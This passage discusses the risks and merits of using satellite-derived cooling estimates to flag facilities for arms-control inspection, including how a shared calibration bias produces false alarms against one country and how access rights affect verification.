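The main argument against using satellites this way is that governments may treat a flag as proof of cheating. A bias shared by all of one country's sites would make that especially damaging. If the cooling formula overestimated that country's equipment by 20%, the 5% rule would flag about 17 of every 100 sites that were exactly at their caps. The false alarms would all fall on the same country and would look to the other side like a pattern of cheating. The Soviet Union was in roughly this position from 1976.

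Each visit risks exposing secrets. Daley describes a cycle that could follow, in which a country restricts access because it fears spying, the lack of access leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections. A verifier that requested 19 unnecessary visits a year might soon lose the right to visit at all.

Still, most of these problems come from acting on an uncalibrated estimate or having no agreed way to resolve a doubt. So the case for using satellites to trigger inspections is fairly strong if inspectors calibrate the estimates first and have a right to visit flagged sites. If they can't visit, they can't quickly clear up a false alarm, and the verifier would have to limit itself to violations of roughly two and a half times the cap or more.
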